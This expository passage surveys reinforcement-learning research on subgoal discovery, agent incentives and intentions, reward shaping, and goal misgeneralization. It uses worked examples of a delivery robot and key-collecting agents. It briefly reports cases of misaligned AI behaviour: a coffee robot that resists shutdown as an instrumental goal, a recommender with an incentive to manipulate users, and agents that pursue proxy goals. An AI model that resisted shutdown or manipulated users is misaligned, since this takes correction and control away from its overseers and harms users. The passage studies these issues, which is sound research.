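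An agent without a map has to look for bottlenecks in its experience. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that are common on successful runs and rare on failed ones. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the calculation. A state's share of a run is the number of visits to that state divided by the length of the run. Its score is the product of its shares of the successful runs, multiplied by one minus its share of each failed run. States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

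Suppose that a robot is learning a route on which it drives over a mat between the key and the door. It has completed four runs of five states each:

- success: A, key, mat, door, parcel
- success: A, key, mat, door, parcel
- failure: A, ramp, A, ramp, A
- failure: A, key, A, ramp, A

| State | Share of each success | Share of each failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.0064 |
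| ramp | 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0 |
| key | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0.032 |
| mat | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.04 |
| door | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.04 |

A threshold of 0.03 correctly selects the key and the door, but it also selects the mat, which the robot could have driven around. The mat scores as high as the door. It scores higher than the key because the robot once picked up the key and then failed. More varied runs would eventually correct this error if the robot avoided the mat in some of them, but a well-trained robot repeats the same route and would not produce such runs.

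Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, object that this method works only after the agent has succeeded at least once, and usually many times. It also misses bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal. They instead use a graph of all the states and the possible moves between them. A state's betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other states that pass through it. The subgoals are the states with higher betweenness than their neighbours. In a taxi task, this method picked out collecting the passenger and arriving at the destination, similar to the subtasks people write by hand. In noughts and crosses, with paths to a win given more weight, it picked out positions from which the player could set up two winning threats at once. Agents that used these subgoals learned faster than agents with randomly chosen ones.

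Basic betweenness requires the full graph, which is rarely available for a large task. *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (2024) presents a method that finds bottlenecks without building the full graph and that still worked in environments with up to 50% randomness. But according to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, most bottleneck methods struggle with large, continuous environments, and researchers do not yet understand well how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward.

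Even with a complete list, a designer couldn't tell from the through-values that the robot doesn't need the mat. On that robot's route, the parcel reward comes on the fourth step, so the parcel component at A is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The key, the mat and the door each have a parcel through-value of 7.29, because the robot passes all three before it delivers anything. To find out which of them the robot needs, the designer would have to remove each one and measure how much value the robot loses.

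## Labelling means by intervention

Removing the mat doesn't change the step on which the robot delivers its parcel, but removing the key delays or prevents the delivery. On the causal view, something is a means only if changing it would change what the agent gains or does. The key and the mat both appear in all of the robot's usual runs, so to tell them apart, a designer has to intervene by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, either in the world or in a model of it.

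### Drawing what depends on what

A causal influence diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for each source of reward, and nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent has a reason to control. For the robot at A, the main chain is:

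choice of route → key in hand → door open → parcel delivered → reward

Another arrow runs from the choice of route to "passes the sign", which refers to the sign on the wall beside the key. No arrow leads out of "passes the sign".

A structural causal influence model adds rules that determine each variable's value from chance and the variables that point to it. The decision has no rule until the agent picks a policy. An intervention replaces a rule. For example, it might replace "the door is open if the robot has the key" with "the door is open".

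An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its expected reward depends on the influence its decision has on X. To check, let X take the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision affects everything else as usual. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

expected reward with X as it would be under d ≠ expected reward

Let d be the decision to skip the key. If the robot fetches the key but the door stays as it would have been under d, the robot meets a locked door and earns nothing. It therefore has an incentive to control the door. If it fetches the key but somehow misses the sign, it earns as much as before, so it has no incentive to control the sign. A split critic's zero-weight components had the same value for the key and the sign.

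Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram's arrows alone can rule out an incentive. If a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward, at least one set of rules produces an incentive on X, and none does otherwise. In one of their examples, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change a user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate the user. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that no chain runs through the changed opinions to the reward.

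The answer for each variable is only yes or no. The key and the charger both lie on a chain to the parcel, but the diagram doesn't show that losing the charger would be worse. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of incentives. They add that someone has to know the causal structure first, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to dependencies that change over time.

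### What an agent intends

An agent with an incentive to do something may still act for other reasons. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect.

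Their example of instrumental goals is a robot that fetches coffee. It gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before it has finished. The robot could leave any of these steps out of its plan if that step were certain to happen anyway, so it intends all of them, along with the coffee. A split critic leaves means like resisting shutdown unlabelled, because staying on helps with every reward term.

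People often act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. If only one of these outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, giving might still be better than keeping the money. Ward and colleagues therefore consider sets of outcomes, and count an outcome as intended only if it belongs to a set with no superfluous members. This excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives. A similar condition excludes lucky outcomes. A video app gains viewing time when a user falls asleep with it running, but it did not intend this gain if the gain would have happened whatever the app showed.

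In the formal version, an agent that follows policy π intended a set of outcomes Y if no smaller set would do and, for some alternative policy π̂,

expected reward under π ≤ expected reward under π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π

For the delivery robot, π is the usual route, which goes by way of the key and is worth 11.745. Driving straight to the door is worth nothing while the door is locked. If the door is guaranteed to be open, the direct route is worth 13.05, more than π, so the robot intended to open the door. Giving the robot a key at A also makes the direct route worth 13.05, so the robot intended to get the key. Guaranteeing that the robot passes the sign doesn't improve any alternative to π, so passing the sign was a side effect.

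The result can depend on which alternatives the designer considers. If the designer considers only the detour, which is worth 9.513, having the key adds no value because the detour avoids the door. The designer would then conclude that the robot never intended to get the key.

Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. The agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to a reward. But for intention, the diagram must represent the agent's own beliefs. In an example from philosophy, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

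### Judging intentions by behaviour

A designer can rarely examine a neural network's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when an observer fixes that outcome in the actual environment. They proved that the two definitions agree if the agent finds the best policy after every intervention and follows its original plan only when that plan is strictly better than the alternative. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately.

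They applied the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin in front of an agent trained on such levels, the agent still travelled to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Agents trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of them, so they did intend to get it.

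Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change suggests that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help.

In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. The researchers then added a condition that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys until the user said "monkey", then hinted at bananas. Getting the user to say "monkey" was a means, which GPT-4 stopped pursuing once it was achieved. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't establish how reliably GPT-4 behaved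 this way.

In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Alternatively, naming the explosive may have changed how GPT-4 weighed helpfulness against harm. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the outcome the researchers wanted to fix.

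### How much value depends on the key?

A related paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), offers a rough interpretation of a control incentive, namely that the agent would lose reward if it could no longer control the variable. The size of such a loss is what the yes-or-no criteria leave out. For a means m and a reward term c, the knock-out loss is

L꜀(s, m) = V꜀(s) − V꜀(s without m)

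The last term is the component's value at s when m is unavailable, which depends on whether the agent can adapt. If the robot at A can replan, it takes the detour, delivers the parcel on the fifth step and collects the sample on the sixth. Its components are then 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561 and 0.9⁵ × 5 = 2.952. If its policy is fixed, it drives to where the key used to be, goes on to the locked door and earns nothing.

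| Means removed | Can the robot replan? | Parcel loss | Sample loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key at A | yes | 1.539 | 0.693 | 2.232 |
| key at A | no | 8.1 | 3.645 | 11.745 |
| charger at B | yes | 8.1 | 3.645 | 11.745 |
| charger at B | no | 8.1 | 3.645 | 11.745 |

These figures distinguish a key that saves time from a charger that the robot needs. Both have a parcel through-value of 8.1, because all of the parcel value comes after the robot reaches them and through-value does not subtract what the robot could earn without them. Subtracting the detour's 6.561 leaves the key's loss of 1.539, whereas at B there is nothing to subtract. A designer can also infer from the large gap between the key's two losses that the robot relies on the key but could learn to manage without it.

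Knock-out loss also works for conditions that already hold. Being switched on and being blue each had a through-value of 11.745 at A. Switching the robot off removes all of that value, while repainting it removes none. Continued operation therefore gets a label under both reward terms.

The losses for different means still aren't additive. If the robot can replan, the loss is 2.232 whether the designer removes the key, bricks up the door, or does both. The designer also has to specify what counts as removal. Bricking up the door and taking it off its hinges both remove it, but taking it off its hinges would help the robot.

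Removing a means can even raise one component of value. When the parcels were in a locked store with samples outside, removing the key would have lowered parcel value by 8.1 and raised sample value by 0.855. Comparing fetching the key with ignoring it gave the same figures because the robot could choose to do without the key.

The trained critic generally can't supply the second term of the formula because it learned its values with the key in place. For a fixed policy, the designer can run the agent without the key and add up each reward term separately. To allow for replanning, the designer has to retrain the agent or compute a new plan from a model of the environment.

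### Leaving the door open

Knock-out loss measures how useful the key is for earning reward, not whether the robot wants it only for that reason. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't separate the two cases either, because an agent intends its ends as well as its means. A robot that wants the key for its own sake would also stop looking if someone handed it one.

The designer can instead leave the door open, so that the key has no use. This is a guarantee test on the key's purpose, which is to open the door. More generally, a link-cutting test breaks the connection between a means and its end and checks whether the agent still pursues the means. Changing the lock would also break the connection.

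| Change | Robot wants the key only for the door | Robot also wants the key for itself |
|---|---|---|
| key handed over at A | drives straight to the door | drives straight to the door |
| door left open | drives straight to the door | fetches the key first |
| lock changed | takes the detour | fetches the key first |

The last column assumes that the robot values the key enough to make the trip. With the door open, going by way of the key lowers the value of the route by 1.305, from 13.05 to 11.745. If the robot values the key at 1 for its own sake, it skips the key and passes the test, even though it still values the key. The test is more sensitive if the robot chooses between two equally short routes, one of which has a useless key on it.

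*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests of both kinds in small grid worlds. The agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. When they offered two equally good paths, it picked up a useless key 67.3% of the time, compared with presumably about half the time for an agent with no preference. This is evidence that the agent favours picking up keys, but not that a means became an end during the task. Language models are trained on text that describes many useful keys, so the agent may simply have treated this one as useful too.

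An agent may also fail the test because it has not yet learned that the link is broken, so continued pursuit of the subgoal counts as terminalized value only if it persists after repeated experience of the broken link. Further training does not always remove old preferences. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents kept valuing features of their first training goal after a second training stage with a different goal.

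The designer must also check that the agent can tell the link is broken. If the robot's camera can't distinguish an open door from a closed one, fetching the key is still a sensible plan.

### Outcome devaluation in animals

Psychologists have used a version of this design for decades. They make the food unappealing, instead of disconnecting the lever from it, and see whether the animal still works for it. The classic experiments are in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another regardless of what they did. The researchers then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food.

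The rats were tested in extinction, meaning that pressing the lever produced no food. They therefore could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, so any difference had to come from what they already knew. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than a control group with an equally strong aversion to a different food, so feeling ill could not explain the difference. The rats were evidently pressing the lever for that particular food.

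More recent experiments often use fullness instead of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice, once after filling up on the flavour it had earned and once after filling up on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

In *On the origin of the reward function* (2025), a review of how people and animals acquire new ends, Rigoli gives the most weight to a different result. In *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (2005), Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues taught rats that a cue came before a sugar solution, then paired the solution with illness. Given a lever that produced only the cue, the rats pressed it anyway. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in its own right.

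The experiment is good evidence that the cue's value no longer depended on the sugar's current value, but weaker evidence that the cue had become a lasting end. Rigoli proposes that the cue had acquired a cached value, which the rats then treated as a reward, and a cached value can be out of date. He also reports that animals gradually stop working for such cues after repeatedly encountering them without the original reward. Related research suggests that this may not erase the value, because responses to a cue can return in a different place or after some time. It is still unclear whether animals also start working for the cue again.

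An animal may also persist because it hasn't yet experienced the change. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Immediately after one session with sugar water as the reward, half of the rats received an injection that made them ill. The others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In an extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

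In a second experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats did perform the first action less. Balleine and colleagues think that different motivational processes control early and late actions. The earlier action persisted until the rats had tasted the sugar water again and found it unpleasant. A designer who cuts a link at the end of a long plan should therefore expect the first steps to adjust last.

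Experiments with people show why researchers should check whether each subject still wants the reward. In some earlier studies, most participants kept responding for a food after eating their fill of it, even after only a day's training, and researchers interpreted this as habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the food with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and after training they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money.

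Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour and the other 36 changed theirs less. Three days of training made people no more habitual than one day. Those who changed less also rated the costly item as more pleasant, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. How well the devaluation had worked correlated only moderately (0.32) with how much people changed, so ineffective devaluation can't account for every case. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker correlations of the same kind when they reanalysed two of the earlier studies.

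### Spare keys and long plans

A designer who removes one thing at a time can miss a means that has a substitute. Suppose a spare key hangs beside the first. Removing either key leaves the robot's value unchanged, so both appear useless, but removing both lowers it by 2.232. To be certain of finding such cases, the designer would have to test combinations. Twenty candidate means have 190 pairs and 1,048,575 combinations of any size, and the designer may need to retrain the agent for each one.

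The definition of intention has the same problem because it requires a search for minimal sets. Ward and colleagues call this search infeasible in practice, even for CoinRun. They could conclude that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour, but they could not rule out that it was one reason among several.

Their definition and the instrumental control incentive also cover only a single decision. Both can apply to long tasks if the robot's choice of a whole policy counts as that decision. But they then treat the plan as fixed from the start, and don't separate the robot's reason for turning left on the second step from its reason for setting out.

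Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a measure that works at every step. From a model of the environment, they calculate the highest and lowest probability with which any policy could bring about an event. The gap between the two is the agent's scope of agency, which is small when the agent has little influence. The intention quotient locates the agent's own policy within that gap:

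(agent's probability − lowest probability) / (highest probability − lowest probability)

At A, the robot could make certain that it reaches the key or that it avoids it. It always reaches the key, so the quotient is 1. The quotient for passing the sign is also 1, because the robot passes it on every trip to the key. On a single route, the measure therefore can't distinguish a means from a side effect. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deal with inconclusive cases by generating altered scenarios until they have enough evidence or reach a set limit. Here the evidence already looks conclusive, so the designer would have to know to try a scenario with the key somewhere else.

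Another way to intervene is to edit the critic's input without changing the environment. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this with an agent that collects items and unlocks achievements in a game. The researchers added items to the inventory in the critic's input and expected the predicted value to fall. The results supported their explanation that the critic uses a fuller inventory as a sign that less reward remains. This kind of edit takes one calculation instead of a new training run, but it measures only what the critic has learned to associate with an item. A useful tool could lower the critic's estimate because agents that own one have usually collected most of the rewards already.

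## Can values show that a means has become an end?

If a split critic keeps assigning value to a key the robot no longer needs, it has to record that value under some reward term. The delivery robot's critic has only two components, parcel and sample, so terminalized value would appear under one or both of them, and the labels would not reveal it. But the value would also be too high, which a designer can detect by comparing the reward the critic predicts with the reward the robot collects. How much this comparison reveals depends on why the value is too high.

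### Three reasons for a high value

A designer who finds a high value on having the key should consider three explanations:

- **Correct value:** the key still opens the door, and the value is the discounted reward that follows.
- **Outdated or over-generalized value:** the key used to lead to reward, or leads to reward in similar places, but is useless here.
- **Paid means:** the reward function itself gives the robot something for getting the key.

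The key is an end in the strict sense only if the agent is rewarded for the key itself, and in that case the critic's value for it may be perfectly accurate. A value left over from when the key was useful counts as terminalized, but it is weak evidence of a lasting attachment unless it persists after the agent has repeatedly found the key useless.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that agents kept valuing features of an earlier goal. The 96 agents each trained in two stages of 3 million steps. An agent might first learn to reach a red cross in a maze and then a black ring. The researchers inferred what it valued from which of two objects it reached first in new mazes, not from a critic. In these runs, each second-stage maze contained only the current goal. The agents never had to pass up the old goal to reach the new one, so they had little opportunity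 to learn that the old one had become worthless.

### When paying for a means changes nothing

Suppose the door is locked and the reward function pays 2 for getting the key. The robot at A has the same best route with or without the payment:

| Route from A | Value without payment | Value with payment |
|---|---|---|
| By way of the key | 11.745 | 13.745 |
| Detour | 9.513 | 9.513 |

Someone watching the robot fetch the key therefore can't tell whether the key is a means or an end. They also can't tell whether the key is over-valued, because the robot would take the same route if it were.

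Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged in every environment. They proved that potential-based shaping, in which a step from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), always does. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

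The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the run starts but not on what the agent does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that later work added the requirement that the potential be 0 when a run ends.

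The theorem also includes the converse, that any extra reward without this form leads to a worse policy in some environment. A flat reward of 2 for the key is not potential-based because it is never subtracted later. It does no harm while the door is locked, but it makes the robot fetch a useless key when the door is open.

Raising the parcel's reward to 20 or moving the key one step further away doesn't reveal the reward for the key, because the key route remains best with or without that reward. Opening the door reveals it only if it exceeds 1.305, the value lost by making the trip. A choice between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, would reveal a much smaller reward.

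Opening the door is the link-cutting test again. To separate an outdated value from a payment, the robot also needs time to learn:

| Reason for the high value | Door locked | Door open, first runs | Door open, after many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | fetches key | goes straight to door | goes straight to door |
| Outdated or over-generalized value | fetches key | fetches key | goes straight to door |
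| Large enough payment for the key | fetches key | fetches key | fetches key |

The last column assumes that the robot keeps learning and can see that the door is open. A neural network may also fail to correct the value if it represents open and locked doors similarly.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) discusses combining behaviour from several tasks as a general way to narrow down what an agent's reward function could be. This method cannot reveal a potential-based reward, however many environments the designer tries, because the best policies in each environment are the same with or without that reward. In that case I would not call the key an end, at least judging by the best behaviour, although a log of rewards would include one for the key.

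Even watching the robot learn may not show whether it is receiving shaping rewards or started with mistaken values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its values. Both make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. If the key has a potential of 2, for example, a robot that receives the shaping rewards would behave just like one that receives none but starts out valuing the key state 2 too highly. An observer would need to see the rewards to tell them apart.

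### An over-valued key

Now suppose that the door stands open, there is no payment for the key, and the critic's parcel component for the key state is 11 instead of 9. All its other values are correct. The robot at A chooses between two next states:

| Next state | Parcel | Sample | Total | Value from A (total × 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 13.05 |
| Key, correct value | 9 | 4.05 | 13.05 | 11.745 |
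| Key, as the critic values it | 11 | 4.05 | 15.05 | 13.545 |

Since 13.545 is more than 13.05, the robot fetches a key it doesn't need. In a reward difference explanation, fetching the key scores 0.9 × 11 − 0.9 × 10 = +0.9 for the parcel and 0.9 × 4.05 − 0.9 × 4.5 = −0.405 for the sample. Fetching the key delays both the parcel and the sample, but a designer would read these scores as showing that the robot fetches the key for the sake of the parcel and accepts a slightly later sample.

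The excess of 2 is wrongly labelled "parcel", and it makes the parcel value too high. If the designer starts the robot at the key and records its parcel rewards, the parcel arrives on the second step and contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9, not 11. The sample component matches what the robot collects. The designer can therefore detect the terminalized value even though it is mislabelled.

The designer can also find where the error enters. On the step from key to door, the parcel component's temporal-difference error is 0.9 × 10 − 11 = −2. If the critic had instead expected about 12.22 for delivering the parcel, the key's value would still be 11, but the door's would be about 12.22. The error would then appear on the step from door to parcel instead of the step from key to door.

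The gap of 2 does not show what caused it, because different causes could produce the same gap. The critic might have learned the 11 when parcels behind this door were worth more. It might be a network trained on many locked doors and few open ones. The 11 might also be an accident of training, like the small positive errors that bootstrapping amplified in the HRA agent for Lunar Lander.

A payment for the key can escape the comparison altogether. Suppose the reward function pays 1.8 for reaching the key, and whoever wrote it included the payment in the parcel term:

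| Reason for the high value | Predicted parcel reward for fetching the key | Measured parcel reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Over-valued key | 9.9 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Payment of 1.8 within the parcel term | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |

An over-valued key and a reward given with the key lead to the same prediction at A and the same choice of route, but the critic's prediction is correct only in the second case. To find that reward, the designer has to check when the parcel rewards arrive and see that 1.8 of the total comes with the key.

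The comparison takes more runs when the reward is uncertain. If the parcel is there only half the time but is worth 20, the correct parcel component at the key is still 9, but each run yields either 18 or 0. After 100 runs, the average would typically be off by about 0.9, so a gap of 2 would only just be detectable.

Further learning shrinks the excess but may not remove it. With a step size of 0.1, each trip to the key removes a tenth of what is left, so the excess falls from 2 to 1.8, then 1.62, 1.458 and 1.312. The robot fetches the key only while the excess is above 1.45, the difference between the door's value and the key's correct value. It therefore makes four trips and then goes straight to the door. The remaining 1.312 stays in the table because the robot must visit the key to correct it and no longer does. The robot now behaves as it should, and a designer who measured rewards only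 along its usual route would find nothing wrong.

### The agent that collected too many keys

A real agent has made a similar mistake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a maze game called Keys and Chests. An agent collects a key by walking over it, and opens a chest by walking over it while holding a key, which uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward, so a key is purely a means.

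In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful and an agent that picked up every key it saw would do well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues used an actor–critic method and, as in their other experiments, trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. None of the training levels were of the test kind.

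In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and its average reward was much lower than in training. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the top right of the screen, while chests remained unopened. This looks like a learned attraction to anything that resembles a key, rather than a sensible plan to open chests.

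Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn because keys appear more often than opened chests. The discount factor of 0.999 per step may also have contributed, since a 20-step detour for a surplus key lowers the present value of the next chest by only about 2%. Even an agent that met surplus keys in training would have had little reason to avoid them, unless it ran out of time.

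The agent was never rewarded for collecting keys, so direct reward can't explain any high value it placed on them. The experiment is good evidence of over-generalization but weaker evidence that keys had become a lasting end, because the agent had no chance to learn from the new levels. The evidence is also only behavioural. Langosco and colleagues examined their critic's values in another game, CoinRun, but reported no such analysis for Keys and Chests, so we don't know whether this critic over-valued keys or by how much.

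Language models show a similar attraction without any training on the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 75% of the agent's wrong moves in a maze with a key but no door were towards the key.

### Levels that tell keys from chests

Training can't teach an agent the difference between wanting keys and wanting chests if the agent never encounters a surplus key. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines how many levels with surplus keys an agent needs, and whether a training method can find those levels automatically.

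They compare a true goal, such as opening chests, with a proxy goal, such as collecting keys as well as chests. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy earns a return on the true goal more than C below the best possible. The robot's locked-door level is non-distinguishing when the key bonus is small, and its open-door level is distinguishing when the bonus is large enough.

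Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest, so its average is within 0.01 of the best. If training can stop within 0.01 of the best, it may stop at this policy. If all the levels after training are distinguishing by a margin of 0.5, the same policy could lose more than 0.5 on average. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not show that it is likely.

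The second theorem concerns a different aim, minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. Minimax regret training tries to make the agent's worst regret as small as possible, using an adversary that searches for levels where regret is large. An ideal policy that can see the whole level has no regret on any level, so a policy within 0.01 of this ideal has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels, however rare the distinguishing levels were to begin with.

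Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games, including their own version of Keys and Chests. A mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid and earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens. An ordinary training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a distinguishing one has 10 keys and 3 chests. A run ends after 128 steps, or earlier if the mouse has opened every chest the keys allow. The split between the two kinds of level isn't perfect, because an agent that values keys as an end may pick them up too early even when they are scarce, and a surplus key may lie on the best route.

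The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They trained each agent for 400 million steps and tested it on surplus-key levels. Domain randomization, the standard method, samples levels from the mix. Of the two regret-based methods, prioritized level replay keeps the levels with the highest regret and trains the agent on them again, while ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls and objects but not change the number of keys or chests.

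Both regret-based methods require a figure for the best possible return. The researchers tried an exact figure, which a program found by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests, and an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved on the level.

| Training method | Result in Keys and Chests |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Over-collected keys until about 10% of levels had surplus keys |
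| Prioritized replay, estimated regret | Did not pick out surplus-key levels |
| Prioritized replay, exact regret | Practised surplus-key levels more often than they occurred in the mix |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | Did worse than domain randomization |
| ACCEL, exact regret | Avoided the problem at every nonzero share tested |

The need for 10% is surprisingly high, since Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in only 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved their agents. Some of the difference may arise because collecting surplus keys does little harm. An agent that misses a moved coin gets no reward, whereas an agent with too many keys can still open its chests if it has time.

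The estimate failed because chests are rare in surplus-key levels, so the agent seldom does well there by accident. If an agent always wastes time on keys, it has no good run to compare with, and its estimated regret stays low. Measuring an agent against its own record makes consistent errors hard to detect. A critic's predictions have the advantage that they can be checked against measured reward without knowing the best possible return, but a critic that correctly predicts the result of wasting time will pass this check.

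To check that low scores came from agents seeking keys and not from a lack of skill, the researchers also counted the keys the mouse was carrying. There were only three chests, so it needed no more than three keys. Agents with low scores tended to carry more keys, and every agent did well on ordinary levels except the one trained only on levels with surplus keys.

When the mix contained no surplus-key levels, the main versions of these methods had none to find. An ACCEL variant whose edits could change the numbers of keys and chests created such levels. This is useful when a designer suspects that keys matter, but someone still has to design the edits to vary them. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels.

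### When the reward itself confuses means and ends

Marklund and colleagues study what happens when that assumption fails, though in learned reward functions rather than critics. Designers often can't write down what people want, so they train a reward function on people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. In the second case, a method that takes her choice as a sign of enjoyment mistakes a means to health for an end.

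Let r be the true reward, V the value under the best policy, and r̂ the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only rescale the learned reward, with c positive. At β = 1 the learned reward is just the value function, so it pays for a means as much as the means is worth.

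In their example of an agent stuck in an intermediate state, that state has a reward of −1, the goal has a reward of M, and a third, common state has a reward of 0. The long wait takes place in the common state, where an agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε on each step. From the intermediate state, the agent can stay or move straight to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the common state.

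With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others. Its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97. Because there is no discounting, a state's value is how much more reward the agent can expect from it than the long-run average would give. If the common state has a value of 0, the intermediate state has 97.06 and the goal has 99.03. The intermediate state has a negative reward but is almost as valuable as the goal, because it is one step away from a reward that otherwise takes about 100 steps to reach.

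Mixing in a little of that value changes the learned reward a great deal (here with c = 1 and k = 0):

| Degree β | Learned reward, intermediate state | Learned reward, goal | Average learned reward if the agent moves on | Average learned reward if it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 |

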